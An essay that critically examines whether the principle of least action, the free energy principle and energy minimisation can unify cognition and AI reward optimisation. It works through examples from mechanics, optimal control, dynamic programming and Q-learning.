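# Can least action or energy minimisation ground a general theory of cognition and AI reward optimisation?

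## What would it mean for a law of physics to govern thought and reward?

Physicists can use the principle of least action to derive how a ball, a planet or an electromagnetic wave behaves. They assign a number, called the action, to every path a system might take. The action is the sum over time of a quantity called the Lagrangian, which in simple mechanics is kinetic minus potential energy. The system takes a path whose action is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. Karl Friston's free energy principle in neuroscience looks similar. According to this principle, brains and other systems that persist over time behave as if to reduce variational free energy, a statistical quantity that bounds how improbable their observations are under a model. Engineers train AI systems by adjusting them to lower an error score or raise a reward score.

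Some writers hold that all three express one law, and that every system, minds and AI included, reduces some load. "Load" is a stand-in for whatever burden the writer has in mind. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Physical systems follow paths of least action, or settle into states of least energy.
2. Minds and AI systems are physical systems.
3. So minds and AI systems minimise some load too.
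4. Maximising reward is minimising a cost with the sign reversed.
5. So one law covers both cognition and the training of AI.

The argument depends mainly on its opening claim about physics and on the two inferences that begin with "so". Few of the people who make this argument expect anyone to dispute that minds are physical, and the sign reversal is arithmetic.

Popular versions of the argument can make very broad claims. Edge's short essay *The Principle of Least Action* opens by claiming that nature is lazy, and takes the action to be minimal over every interval of time. It ends by suggesting that cosmic and biological evolution happened as they did because this route to intelligent life needed the least action. The essay gives no Lagrangian for the history of life, so nobody could calculate the action of that route or compare it with another.

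### Who has proposed it

George Kingsley Zipf, a Harvard linguist, made the claim about people in *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949). *Data from our man Zipf* (Dodds, 2024) quotes the preface, where Zipf proposes to study behaviour as a natural phenomenon and calls least effort "the primary principle that governs our entire individual and collective behavior". Zipf meant that people look ahead to probable future problems and try to keep their average rate of work low over the whole period, rather than doing whatever is easiest right now. Walford's *Viable Societies Do It the Easy Way* gives the example of roads and bridges, which people spend a lot of energy building to save more later.

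Zipf's best-known application is to words. A speaker would do the least work if one word meant everything, while a listener would do the least work if every meaning had its own word. Zipf argued that this conflict makes word use uneven, and he found that a word's frequency falls roughly as one over its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. He also compared counts of marriages, telephone messages and rail freight with distance. Dodds remarks that the speaker-and-listener idea had no formal theory behind it. The regularities are real, but the counts don't measure effort. Zipf's principle also concerns effort as the person estimates it, so someone who takes the longer road can always be said to have believed it was shorter.

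Friston first applied the free energy principle to the brain in the mid-2000s. He and others later extended it to any "thing" with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, including rocks, trees and societies, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) recast it as a principle of least action over whole paths. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) applies a version of it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The paper describes free energy as the "cost function" of living agents and says the same principle appears to describe intelligence and the physical universe generally.

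Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted laws of motion for cognition like those physics has for matter. His paper *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) starts from Kohtaro Tadaki's mapping between statistical mechanics and computing, in which the length of a program in bits plays the role of the energy of a state. At temperature T, a program of length L gets the weight 2^(−L/T). A 10-bit program outweighs a 20-bit one by about a thousand to one at T = 1 and by about a million to one at T = 1/2, so cooling favours short programs. Goertzel then extends the idea from states to paths. The "caliber" of a path is a normalised count of the ways it can come about. Under his Principle of Maximum Algorithmic Caliber, a modeller who knows only some constraints on a computation should assume the process that maximises an algorithmic version of this quantity. He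 conjectures that such processes have a simple causal structure, and that minds work largely by using structures of this kind to model the world and choose actions.

Goertzel leaves the conjecture unproved and grants that real minds could only approximate the scheme, since no program can compute algorithmic information in general. More importantly for the larger argument, he concedes that unintelligent systems follow paths of stationary path free energy just as intelligent ones do, which makes this a restatement of physics rather than a principle of intelligence. To account for intelligence specifically, he adds goals, which the thermodynamics does not supply. The agent should choose the action that brings its predicted distribution of futures as close as possible to the distribution its goals imply.

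A growing group of physicists and engineers describe learning as a physical law. Guo and Schölkopf (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, postulate that learning obeys least action and recover familiar algorithms from this assumption. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, treat the error score as the potential energy of a fictitious particle and add friction. *Cognitive Action Laws* (2018) defines a "cognitive action" and proposes laws of learning that hold regardless of biology. *Behavior stability and individual differences in Pavlovian extended conditioning* (2018) postulates that an animal minimises an action, a measure of effort, as it learns to link one stimulus with another. *A Variational Latent Equilibrium for Learning in Neuronal Circuits* (2026) postulates an energy for a network of neurons and requires its total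 over time to stay stationary. These papers choose a quantity and then show which equations follow. That can be good science, but the results depend largely on which quantity is chosen.

### The concepts the argument borrows

Energy is the capacity to do work, and physicists measure it in joules. A one-kilogram bag of sugar on a shelf a metre up has about 10 joules more than the same bag on the floor. If it falls, those joules become motion and then mostly heat. The total stays the same, so "settling into least energy" means transferring energy to the surroundings.

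Entropy, in physics, measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what can be seen from outside. Four gas molecules in a box can all be in the left half in only one way, but they can split two and two in six ways, so the even split has the higher entropy. Claude Shannon's entropy for probabilities has the same formula up to a constant factor, and measures average uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. The Edge essay follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes in holding that thermodynamic entropy and uncertainty are the same thing, but concedes that the mathematical basis for this remains controversial.

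Thermodynamic free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, F = E − TS. In a system at fixed temperature and volume, it falls to a minimum, and it can do so while the energy rises. Suppose a chain molecule has one folded shape and 1,000 loose ones, and each loose shape has 5 units more energy. At a temperature of 1 in the same units, the loose shapes together have a free energy of 5 − ln 1000, or about −1.9, compared with 0 for the folded shape, so the chain is mostly loose. At half that temperature, the loose shapes have a free energy of about +1.5, so the chain folds. A living body is not at such a minimum, because food keeps it away from equilibrium. Goertzel makes the related argument that equilibrium thermodynamics is the wrong guide to cognition.

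Probability enters the argument through surprisal, the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability under a model. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance has a surprisal of 10 bits. If a language model gives the next word a probability of one in eight, that word's surprisal is 3 bits. Surprisal depends on the model and the outcome, and doesn't require anyone to feel surprised.

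KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, written D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If a coin is fair and a gambler believes it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence from the truth to his belief is about 0.74 bits, which is his average extra surprisal per toss. If instead the coin lands heads 90% of the time and he believes it is fair, the divergence is about 0.53 bits.

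Loss is the error score of a machine learning system. Gradient descent, the usual way of lowering it, finds the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the opposite way. With one adjustable number w, a loss of (w − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent starting at w = 0 moves w to 0.6, then 1.08, and on towards 3. Vafaii and colleagues describe each step as a trade-off between the predicted fall in loss and a penalty for moving. They also point out that if an engineer records the same parameter in units ten times finer and keeps the step size, each update moves the parameter only a hundredth as far. A thrown ball lands in the same place whether anyone measures in metres or feet, but the updates in plain gradient descent depend on the units unless the engineer corrects for them.

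In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, observes the results and the reward, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 10 at the exit and subtracts 1 for each step, and that from a fork the left route takes four steps and the right route seven. Going left then earns 6 and going right earns 3. A policy of going left 80% of the time earns 5.4 on average, while always going left earns 6. The value of the fork is the greatest total still obtainable from there, which is also 6. Reversing the signs turns the two totals into costs of −6 and −3, so the route with the least cost is the one with the greatest reward. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen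 and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reversal when it enters a rocket's fuel cost as negative reward and when it sets reward equal to minus the Lagrangian.

### Four things "load" can mean

- Metabolic energy: the joules that a body gets from food. For a computer the counterpart is electricity.
- Mental effort: how hard a task is for the person doing it. Zipf's "work" hovers between this and joules, since he writes of work but lets the person estimate it.
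- Computation: steps, running time, memory or data. Guo and Schölkopf separate the number of samples that a learner needs from the computing time it takes, because running many processors in parallel cuts the time and leaves the number of samples where it was. Goertzel's program length belongs here too.
- Prediction error: surprisal or a bound on it, in bits or in nats (the same thing with natural logarithms).

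A low value for one of these quantities often comes with a high value for another. Another month of training can lower a language model's prediction error, but it will use more electricity. A program that counts to a trillion can be three lines long but take a long time to run. Vafaii and colleagues show that even two purely statistical quantities can move in opposite directions. An informative observation increases the divergence between a system's current and old beliefs, and reduces the divergence between its current beliefs and the correct ones. A system that minimised only the divergence from its old beliefs would ignore the evidence.

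A sentence like "the brain minimises energy" is ambiguous until someone specifies which quantity "energy" refers to. RIKEN's *the free energy principle explains neural network behavior*, the research institute's summary of its own study, presents the free energy principle as the basis for any neural network that minimises "energy cost". That phrase could mean joules or the value of a mathematical cost function, and evidence that a network minimises one would not show that it minimises the other.

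### A law, a modelling principle or a definition

The word "principle" is a second source of ambiguity. The claim that brains perform every task on the fewest joules possible is a candidate law, and a single brain that uses more joules than it needs for a task would refute it.

A modelling principle lets a researcher derive equations once the main input has been supplied. For least action, the input is a Lagrangian and the results are equations of motion. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by Friston and colleagues, puts the free energy principle in the same class. Least action, they write, "does not tell you how to throw a ball", though a physicist can use it to simulate the throw. For a brain, the input is a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Choosing a particular generative model commits a researcher to a claim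 that an experiment can refute, but adopting the principle alone does not.

Definitions are true because of how people have agreed to use words. Goertzel's "energy" is program length because Tadaki's translation defines it that way. The encyclopedia entry on Friston's principle stipulates a meaning for "thing", in terms of internal states and a boundary. Its claim that if something exists, its dynamics must minimise variational free energy depends on that definition, though it sounds like a law about everything. The entry also describes the principle as no more open to refutation than calculus.

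The argument must conclude with a law that brains and AI systems could have violated but don't. Much of what its supporters have offered is either a recipe for building models or a definition. I don't think this alone defeats the argument, because a recipe can prove useful through the models people build with it, but then the evidence has to come from those models.

### Where the argument can fail

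Least action may not involve minimising anything. It only requires a stationary path, and Blumenthal and colleagues note that a physical path can be a saddle, where some small changes raise the action and others lower it. The same problem arises in machine learning, where *On the Role of Time in Learning* (2019) calls the least-action reading of learning unsatisfactory because the stationary points are typically saddles.

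Even if particles minimised some quantity, it would not follow that the minds they make up do too. The atoms of someone climbing a mountain for fun obey the same mechanics as the atoms of someone who stays in bed. Since physics permits both, being physical does not by itself make a person save effort. The claim that people do save effort requires a further reason, such as natural selection or learning, and evidence about people.

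The quantities also have to match. Action is measured in joule-seconds, thermodynamic free energy in joules, and variational free energy in bits or nats, while reward has whatever units the designer chooses. Doubling every reward in the maze doesn't change the best route, but a brain that needs twice as many joules needs twice as much food. Formulas with the same mathematical form can describe different quantities, so linking any two of these quantities requires a separate argument.

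Finally, the shared form might be real but explain very little. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) observes that for any law of motion, one can presumably find some Lagrangian that it minimises. If so, learning that a mind minimises something rules out very few ways a mind could work. An engineer could not use that fact to predict how an AI system will behave, let alone to decide which behaviour to reward.

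## Does nature minimise anything when it follows least action?

The phrase "least action" dates from a time when some physicists believed that nature avoids waste. In 1662 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat derived the bending of light at a water surface by assuming that light takes the quickest route. If light is slower in water than in air, a ray saves time by travelling farther in the air and crossing the water more steeply, much as a lifeguard runs farther along the beach to shorten the swim. In 1833 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, in *On a general Method of expressing the Paths of Light*, described Fermat as convinced that light had to take the quickest route because the universe is simple.

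Pierre-Louis Moreau de Maupertuis, who coined the principle's name in the 1740s, thought that light speeds up in water. Least time would then bend the ray the wrong way, so he proposed that nature minimises "action", which he defined as speed multiplied by distance (and, for heavy bodies, by mass). He derived the correct law of refraction, as Fermat had done from least time by assuming that light slows down in water. The measured angles therefore could not show which quantity nature minimises, or whether it minimises anything. Maupertuis later offered his principle as evidence for a wise Creator.

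Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, leaves the Creator aside and argues that the idea of a thrifty nature failed once mathematicians tried to write it down. If nature uses action sparingly, the amount of action needs a meaningful zero and a meaningful sign. Leonhard Euler, who supported Maupertuis, found that changing the sign of the action or adding a constant to it made no difference to the mechanics. He eventually wrote that the difference between a maximum and a minimum was "of no consequence in Nature itself". Patrick d'Arcy objected that action can be rewritten as mass times speed squared, summed over time. Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared was conserved, so it was unclear whether nature was minimising something or keeping it fixed. Maupertuis also needed separate versions of the principle for collisions and for levers.

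Joseph-Louis Lagrange kept the mathematics and dropped the talk of nature's purposes, calling the principle "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". Hamilton thought it had been "suggested by questionable views" and proposed a more accurate name, the law of stationary action.

### From a stationary action to Newton's law

In the modern version, a physicist fixes where and when a motion starts and ends, and compares all the paths x(t) between those two events. The action of a path is S = ∫ L dt. For a single particle, the Lagrangian L is ½mẋ² − V(x), where ẋ is the velocity and V the potential energy.

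To test whether a path is stationary, add a small disturbance εη(t) to it, where ε is a small number and η is any smooth function that is zero at both ends. To first order, the action changes by

δS = ε ∫ [ (∂L/∂x) η + (∂L/∂ẋ) η̇ ] dt.

Integrating the second term by parts moves the time derivative off η. Nothing is left over at the ends, because η is zero there:

δS = ε ∫ [ ∂L/∂x − d/dt (∂L/∂ẋ) ] η dt.

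δS has to be zero for every choice of η. If the expression in square brackets were positive during some short interval, a small bump in η during that interval alone would make δS positive. So the expression must be zero at every moment, which is the Euler–Lagrange equation. For the particle, ∂L/∂x is −V′(x), which is the force, and ∂L/∂ẋ is the momentum mẋ. The equation becomes mẍ = −V′(x), or force equals mass times acceleration.

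The steps also work in reverse, so any path that obeys Newton's law at each moment has a stationary action. None of the steps requires the action to be small.

### A ball in the air

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. With gravity at 10 m/s², we can compare paths of the form x = a·t(2 − t), where a is the peak height in metres. Summed over the flight time, the kinetic energy is 4a²/3 and the potential energy is 40a/3. The action is the first minus the second, or (4a² − 40a)/3 joule-seconds. A higher path lowers the action by adding potential energy, but raises it by requiring the ball to move faster. The action is −32 at a = 4 and a = 6, and reaches its minimum of about −33.3 at a = 5. This is the path the ball actually takes, leaving the hand at 10 m/s and rising 5 metres.

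Paths of other shapes have no less action than the real one. Because potential energy here is proportional to height, adding any disturbance η to the real path changes the action by exactly ½∫η̇² dt, which is never negative. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, count uniform gravity among the few cases where the action is a minimum however long the motion lasts. The thrown ball is therefore about as favourable an example as there is for the view that nature minimises action.

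A ball that stays on the ground for the same 2 seconds starts and ends at the same height as the thrown ball, and its action is 0. The thrown ball has about 33.3 joule-seconds less action but 50 joules more energy, so "least action" does not mean least energy or least effort. A ball on the ground also never jumps up by itself, even though its action would then be lower. The principle identifies a path between two given end events, but the decision to throw the ball comes from outside it.

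The figure of −33.3 depends on where the physicist measures heights from, so it isn't an amount that the ball has used up either. This is the modern form of Euler's difficulty with the budget. If the physicist measures from a point 1 metre lower, the potential energy is 10 joules greater throughout, and the action of every 2-second path falls by 20. The action is then about −53.3 for the thrown ball and −20 for the ball on the ground, but the motion and the gap between the two figures are the same.

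### When the action is not least

With a weight on a spring, even the mathematical minimum can disappear. Suppose the weight sits motionless at its resting point. That is a genuine solution of Newton's law, and its action is 0 over any length of time. Compare it with a trial path b·sin(πt/T), in which the weight moves out a distance b and comes back once in time T. The trial path changes the action by

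(mb²T/4)(π²/T² − ω²),

where ω is the spring's natural frequency in radians per second. The π²/T² comes from the kinetic energy, which is small when the excursion is slow, and the ω² comes from stretching the spring. Once T is longer than half the spring's natural period, the stretching wins and the change is negative.

For a 1 kg weight with a period of 2 seconds and an excursion of 10 cm, the trial path raises the action by about 0.037 joule-seconds if T is half a second, leaves it unchanged if T is 1 second, and lowers it by about 0.037 if T is 2 seconds. A faster wobble with three half-waves in the same 2 seconds raises it by about 0.062. Over 2 seconds, staying at rest is therefore a saddle point of the action, since some small changes to the path lower the action and others raise it.

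Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, proves that below half a period the action really is least. He writes an arbitrary disturbance as u(t)·sin(πt/T) and rearranges the change in action into

½m ∫ [ u̇² + (π²/T² − ω²)u² ] sin²(πt/T) dt.

When T is less than π/ω, both terms in the bracket are positive or zero, so no disturbance can lower the action.

The weight stays still in both the short case and the long one, but whether its action is the least possible depends on the length of time over which the physicist chose to add it up. The Edge essay's claim that nature minimises action over every interval is therefore wrong for a weight on a spring.

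Gray and Taylor extend the result to any particle moving along a line. For every potential, the action is a minimum over short enough times. For most potentials that don't change with time, it is a saddle over long enough times. The change happens at what they call the kinetic focus, the first point where a neighbouring real path from the same start meets the original path again. Similarly, great circles from the north pole of a globe meet again at the south pole, and a great-circle route that continues past the south pole is no longer the shortest way to its destination. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) finds the same change from minimum to saddle in some systems that do not conserve energy.

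The action is never a true maximum, because a fast enough wiggle in the path always adds more kinetic energy than potential energy. Gray and Taylor admit that they mistakenly claimed it could be a maximum, and note that Lagrange did too. The standard example of a maximum, which Jean d'Alembert and d'Arcy raised against Maupertuis, is light reflecting from a concave mirror. That path can be the longest only among routes made of two straight segments that touch the mirror once, and it is easy to find a longer wiggly route.

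One principle of mechanics does involve a real minimum. Carl Friedrich Gauss showed in 1829 that constrained bodies accelerate in the way that differs least, in a weighted sum of squares, from how they would accelerate without the constraints. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope would accelerate downward at 10 m/s² if the slope were not there. Of all the accelerations along the slope, 5 m/s² is closest to that, and it is the block's actual acceleration. The quantity minimised is a distance between two accelerations, which has little to do with saving effort and is always zero for a body with no constraints.

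### Where settling down comes from

The argument for one universal law starts from the premise that physical systems follow paths of least action "or settle into states of least energy". The two halves describe different systems. If the Lagrangian doesn't change with time, the Euler–Lagrange equation implies that kinetic plus potential energy stays constant. The thrown ball has 50 joules when it leaves the hand, at the top and when it comes down. A marble in a perfectly smooth bowl rocks back and forth for ever instead of settling at the bottom.

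Conservation of energy alone doesn't determine how a particle moves. Hanc, Taylor and Tuleja (2005) point out in *Variational mechanics in one and two dimensions* that a particle on a line could reverse direction at any moment without changing its energy. The action principle rules out such reversals without making the particle lose energy.

A real marble settles because of friction. If a drag force −cẋ also acts on a weight on a spring, the equation of motion is mẍ = −kx − cẋ, and the energy changes at the rate −cẋ². The weight therefore loses energy whenever it moves, and it ends up at rest. The lost energy heats the air and the spring.

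Very small objects don't come to complete rest even then, because their surroundings also push on them. At room temperature, a microscopic weight on a spring keeps jiggling with an average energy of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The quantity that falls to a minimum is thermodynamic free energy, a property of the whole distribution of possible states, and it falls only because the object exchanges heat with surroundings at a steady temperature. Gradient descent in machine learning is more like this kind of system than like the thrown ball. Vafaii and colleagues modelled learning as a moving particle and included friction, without which the particle would coast through the point of lowest loss.

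Someone might answer that friction can have a Lagrangian too. Sometimes it can, subject to what mathematicians call the Helmholtz conditions. For a single coordinate, write the equation of motion as G(x, ẋ, ẍ, t) = 0. It is an Euler–Lagrange equation exactly as it stands only if

∂G/∂ẋ = d/dt (∂G/∂ẍ).

For the damped spring, G is mẍ + cẋ + kx. The left side is c and the right side is 0, so the equation fails the test. But multiplying G by e^(ct/m) doesn't change which motions solve the equation, and now both sides equal c·e^(ct/m). The corresponding Lagrangian is

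L = e^(ct/m) (½mẋ² − ½kx²).

This Lagrangian gives the right motion, but it is no longer kinetic minus potential energy. The exponential factor gives later moments more weight. The same Lagrangian also describes a frictionless spring whose mass and stiffness both grow exponentially, so we cannot tell from it whether the system is losing heat.

A suitable multiplier always exists for a system with one coordinate, but some equations of motion with two or more coordinates have none. We can still derive any equation G = 0 from a Lagrangian by inventing an extra variable y and using y·G as the Lagrangian, because requiring a stationary action as y varies gives G = 0. Since this works for every equation, we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has such a Lagrangian. If a writer claims that a dissipative system such as a brain follows least action, it is worth asking whether the Lagrangian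 contains measurable quantities or was built backwards from the equation.

### Does the path aim at anything?

Least action can still seem purposeful, because the calculation uses the end of the path. Richard Feynman asked how light could know which route was quickest, and whether it smelled the neighbouring paths. The usual answer is that no such knowledge is needed, because Newton's law gives the same motion one moment at a time, using only the present position, velocity and force. In the ball example, the physicist supplied the catch at 2 seconds as an input, but someone who knows only that the ball left the hand at 10 m/s can compute the whole flight, including the catch.

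Quantum theory offers a further explanation of why nature's paths have stationary action, which need not be the least. In Feynman's formulation, every path contributes an arrow whose angle is the action divided by ħ, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The action differs by about 1.3 joule-seconds between the ball's real path and the trial path that peaks at 6 metres, so their angles differ by roughly 10³⁴ radians. Away from a stationary path, arrows from neighbouring paths point in all directions and cancel. Near a stationary path, whether it is a saddle or a minimum, the action barely changes, so the arrows line up and add.

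The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem concludes that Feynman's derivation finally removes purpose from the principle. In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, Glick objects that the derivation treats ħ as zero, which it isn't, and that the "interfering" paths run through an abstract space of configurations, so they don't provide an ordinary causal mechanism. He also argues that a principle can reveal something real about the world even if physicists can derive it from a deeper theory.

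But Glick doesn't reintroduce purpose into physics. When a thirsty person drinks, the later state of not being thirsty is good for them and explains why they drink. A light ray doesn't benefit from where it lands, and stationary action is a feature of a whole history, not a state the ray could reach. He suggests treating least action as a constraint on which laws of motion are possible, like the conservation of energy. His evidence is that the principle survived when Einstein's mechanics replaced Newton's. This is reasonable, although the principle survived partly because physicists gave it a new Lagrangian. Such a constraint still wouldn't favour paths that take less energy or effort.

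Least action is equivalent to laws that apply moment by moment, so obeying it is no evidence that a system has purposes. A falling stone obeys it as well as a person reaching for a glass of water does. But the equivalence can't show that a system has no purposes, because the person's particles also obey those moment-by-moment laws.

### Two programs on one computer

In the earlier example of gradient descent, a computer lowers the score (w − 3)² by moving w from 0 towards 3 with a step size of 0.1. A second program is identical except that its step size is −0.1. It raises the score instead, moving w to −0.6, then −1.32, and onwards without limit. In the usual way of storing numbers, the two programs differ by a single bit, which might be one memory cell that holds charge in one case and not in the other.

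Both programs run on the same chip, and the electrons obey the same laws with the same Lagrangian. Only the starting arrangement of the charge differs, and no Lagrangian fixes that. So someone who knew the laws of mechanics perfectly, but not how the memory was set, could not work out whether the machine was a minimiser or a maximiser.

Both programs minimise something, because raising (w − 3)² is the same as lowering −(w − 3)². But they behave in opposite ways, so predicting what a program will do still requires knowing which score it uses and with which sign. A third program prints digits from a random number generator and has no score to raise or lower, yet it also runs on electrons that obey least action. The inference from "its particles follow least action" to "it minimises a load" therefore fails for ordinary software, and it is no better for brains.

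The best reply is to keep the conclusion without relying on the inference. At larger scales, laws can appear that nobody would find by studying single particles. Glick discusses the idea that a principle that holds under many different underlying laws is somewhat independent of them all and can explain things in its own right. Thermodynamic free energy is a familiar example. Another is the chemist Lars Onsager's principle of least dissipation, which Blumenthal and colleagues use to derive equations for systems away from equilibrium.

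Under Onsager's principle, a bead sinking through honey moves at the velocity v that minimises ½ζv² + V′(x)v, where ζ measures the drag. The first term is half the rate at which the bead loses energy to friction, and the second is the rate at which its potential energy changes. The minimum is at v = −V′(x)/ζ. If the bead's effective weight is 0.1 newtons and ζ is 10 newton-seconds per metre, it sinks at 1 cm per second. This is a true minimum of a physical quantity, measured in watts, but the principle holds only when there is enough drag for the bead's inertia not to matter. For random processes farther from equilibrium, Blumenthal and colleagues present lower limits on how much entropy a change must produce, which is a weaker result than a law that the system always produces the least entropy possible.

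So minds or trained AI systems may obey a variational law of their own. Candidates include Friston's paths of least surprisal and the treatment of reward as a negative Lagrangian. But the success of least action for balls and planets lends these candidates very little support. A law of cognition would have to be tested against the behaviour of minds, just as Onsager's principle was tested against the behaviour of systems with friction.

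Researchers who study movement have found it hard to identify what, if anything, a movement minimises. In *Linear Conic Optimization for Inverse Optimal Control*, Pauwels, Henrion and Lasserre (2014) start from recorded trajectories and look for a Lagrangian, or cost function, that would make them optimal. They note that whether living things move optimally is debated, and that the cost function behind a movement is often unknown or different from what intuition suggests. Too many cost functions also fit the same data. One that is zero everywhere makes every movement optimal, and adding a term that depends only on where and when a movement starts and ends doesn't change which path between those points is best. A harder test than fitting the recorded movements is whether the same cost function predicts how a person will move in a new situation, which the paper deliberately leaves out.

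## Is maximising reward the same mathematics as least action?

Maximising reward and following least action are the same calculation in one special case. The general problem of maximising reward belongs to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system well, which took its modern form in the 1950s. For example, suppose a rocket has to reach a target on time. Its state x includes its position, velocity and remaining fuel, and the control u is the thrust. The state changes at a rate g(x, u). An engineer assigns a reward r(x, u) per second, which is negative while the rocket burns fuel, and may also assign a final reward that depends on where the rocket ends up. The task is to choose u at each moment to maximise the total reward.

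Blumenthal and colleagues turn this problem into mechanics with three choices. They make the control the velocity, so g(x, u) = u. They set the reward per second to minus the Lagrangian, r = −L. And they require the path to end at a given place, which the engineer can enforce with a final reward of zero there and minus infinity everywhere else. The total reward of a path is then minus its action, so the path with the most reward has the least action.

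### Momentum as the slope of future reward

The motion has to obey ẋ = g(x, u). A standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the total, multiplied by a new quantity p(t) called a Lagrange multiplier:

∫ [ r(x, u) + p·(g(x, u) − ẋ) ] dt.

The added part is zero for any motion that obeys the constraint, so it doesn't change the total. The terms without ẋ make up the control Hamiltonian:

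H(x, p, u) = p·g(x, u) + r(x, u).

The best control maximises H at every moment. The total must also stay unchanged, to first order, under small changes of x. Integrating by parts moves the time derivative from x to p, which turns this condition into ṗ = −∂H/∂x.

For a particle with L = ½mu² − V(x), the control Hamiltonian is pu − ½mu² + V(x). It is largest when u = p/m, so the multiplier p is the particle's momentum. At that value of u, H equals the total energy, p²/2m + V(x). The equation for the multiplier, ṗ = −V′(x), is Newton's law.

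Richard Bellman's method, dynamic programming, reaches the same place by working backward from the end. It uses the value function J(x, t), the greatest total reward still obtainable from state x at time t. That total must equal the reward from one short step plus the greatest total obtainable from wherever the step leads:

J(x, t) = max over u of [ r(x, u) dt + J(x + g(x, u) dt, t + dt) ].

This is Bellman's equation. Expanding the last term to first order in dt and cancelling J(x, t) from both sides gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

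∂J/∂t + max over u of [ r(x, u) + g(x, u)·∂J/∂x ] = 0.

The expression in brackets is the control Hamiltonian with ∂J/∂x in place of p. Along the best path, p equals ∂J/∂x wherever J is smooth, so a particle's momentum is the slope of its value function.

For example, suppose a 2 kg puck has 3 seconds to travel 6 metres across frictionless ice. The path of least action is a steady 2 m/s, with an action of 12 joule-seconds, so the value function is −12. If the puck were 1 cm nearer the target with the same time left, the least action would be about 11.96. The value therefore rises by 0.04 over 0.01 metres, or 4 per metre, which equals the puck's momentum of 2 kg × 2 m/s = 4 kg m/s.

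### One grid solved twice

A small grid illustrates the difference between comparing whole paths and working backward. The grid has three rows of squares, ABC, DEF and GHI. A traveller must get from A to I, moving only right or down, and receives a penalty on entering each square. The penalty is 1 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D, 5 for E, 2 for F, 2 for G, 1 for H and 1 for I.

The six routes have total costs of 10 for ABCFI, 9 for ABEFI, 8 for ABEHI, 11 for ADEFI, 10 for ADEHI and 7 for ADGHI. The best route, ADGHI, has the higher-cost first step. A traveller who always took the lower-cost next step would go through B, for a total of 8.

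Bellman's method starts at I, where the remaining cost is 0. The cost from F or H is 1. From E, going right costs 2 + 1 = 3 and going down costs 1 + 1 = 2, so the least cost is 2. Working backward the same way gives the least cost from each remaining point.

| Square | Cost of entering | Least cost from there to I | Best next square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | D |
| B | 1 | 7 | E |
| C | 6 | 3 | F |
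| D | 3 | 4 | G |
| E | 5 | 2 | H |
| F | 2 | 1 | I |
| G | 2 | 2 | H |
| H | 1 | 1 | I |
| I | 1 | 0 | – |

Both methods give the route ADGHI at a cost of 7, or a value of −7 if costs are treated as negative rewards. But the backward method also gives the best route for a traveller who ends up at B by mistake, and it scales much better. An 11 by 11 grid has 184,756 routes, but only 100 squares where the traveller has a choice.

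### Where reward and action come apart

The match holds only for paths that minimise the action, because a saddle does not maximise reward. The weight on a spring in the previous section stays at rest for 2 seconds. That path is a saddle, and a 10 cm excursion would lower the action from 0 to about −0.037. If the reward is minus the Lagrangian, that excursion would give a reward of about 0.037. An excursion of 1 metre would give 3.7 and one of 10 metres would give 370, so for an ideal spring there is no best path.

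Mechanics problems in this form fix both ends of the path. In most reward problems the end is free, and the final reward determines it. Blumenthal and colleagues show that the multiplier at the end must equal the slope of the final reward. Suppose an agent moves for 1 second, loses ½u² points per second at speed u, and receives a final reward of 3 points per metre travelled. The multiplier p is then 3 throughout, the best speed is 3 m/s, and the agent travels 3 metres for a total of 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 points. If an engineer cuts the final reward to 2 points per metre, the best destination moves to 2 metres.

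When moves are noisy, a single best path is not enough. If a traveller who tries to go from A to D slips to B one time in five, the average cost is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2. Trying for D is still best, but the traveller needs a policy that also covers what to do at B. In the continuous equation, noise of strength ε adds a term (ε/2)∂²J/∂x², and the quantity to maximise becomes an average over possible paths.

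Reinforcement learning also often discounts later rewards, which can change what is best. If each move in the grid counts half as much as the one before, ADGHI costs 3 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 4.375 and ABEHI costs only 3.875, so the short-sighted route wins. Discounting has an odd counterpart in mechanics. Multiplying an ordinary Lagrangian by e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate, changes the equation of motion to

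mẍ = −V′(x) + ρmẋ.

The new term looks like friction with the wrong sign, so it speeds the particle up. An agent that has a deadline and cares less about later costs behaves the same way, because it does best to move slowly at first and hurry at the end.

So far the reward and the dynamics have been known in advance, but reinforcement learning is for cases where they aren't. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. Suppose a learner in the grid estimates that moving from A to D leads to a total of −5. It makes the move, receives a reward of −3, and estimates −4 for the best continuation from D. These add up to −7, so with a learning rate of one half it changes its estimate from −5 to −6.

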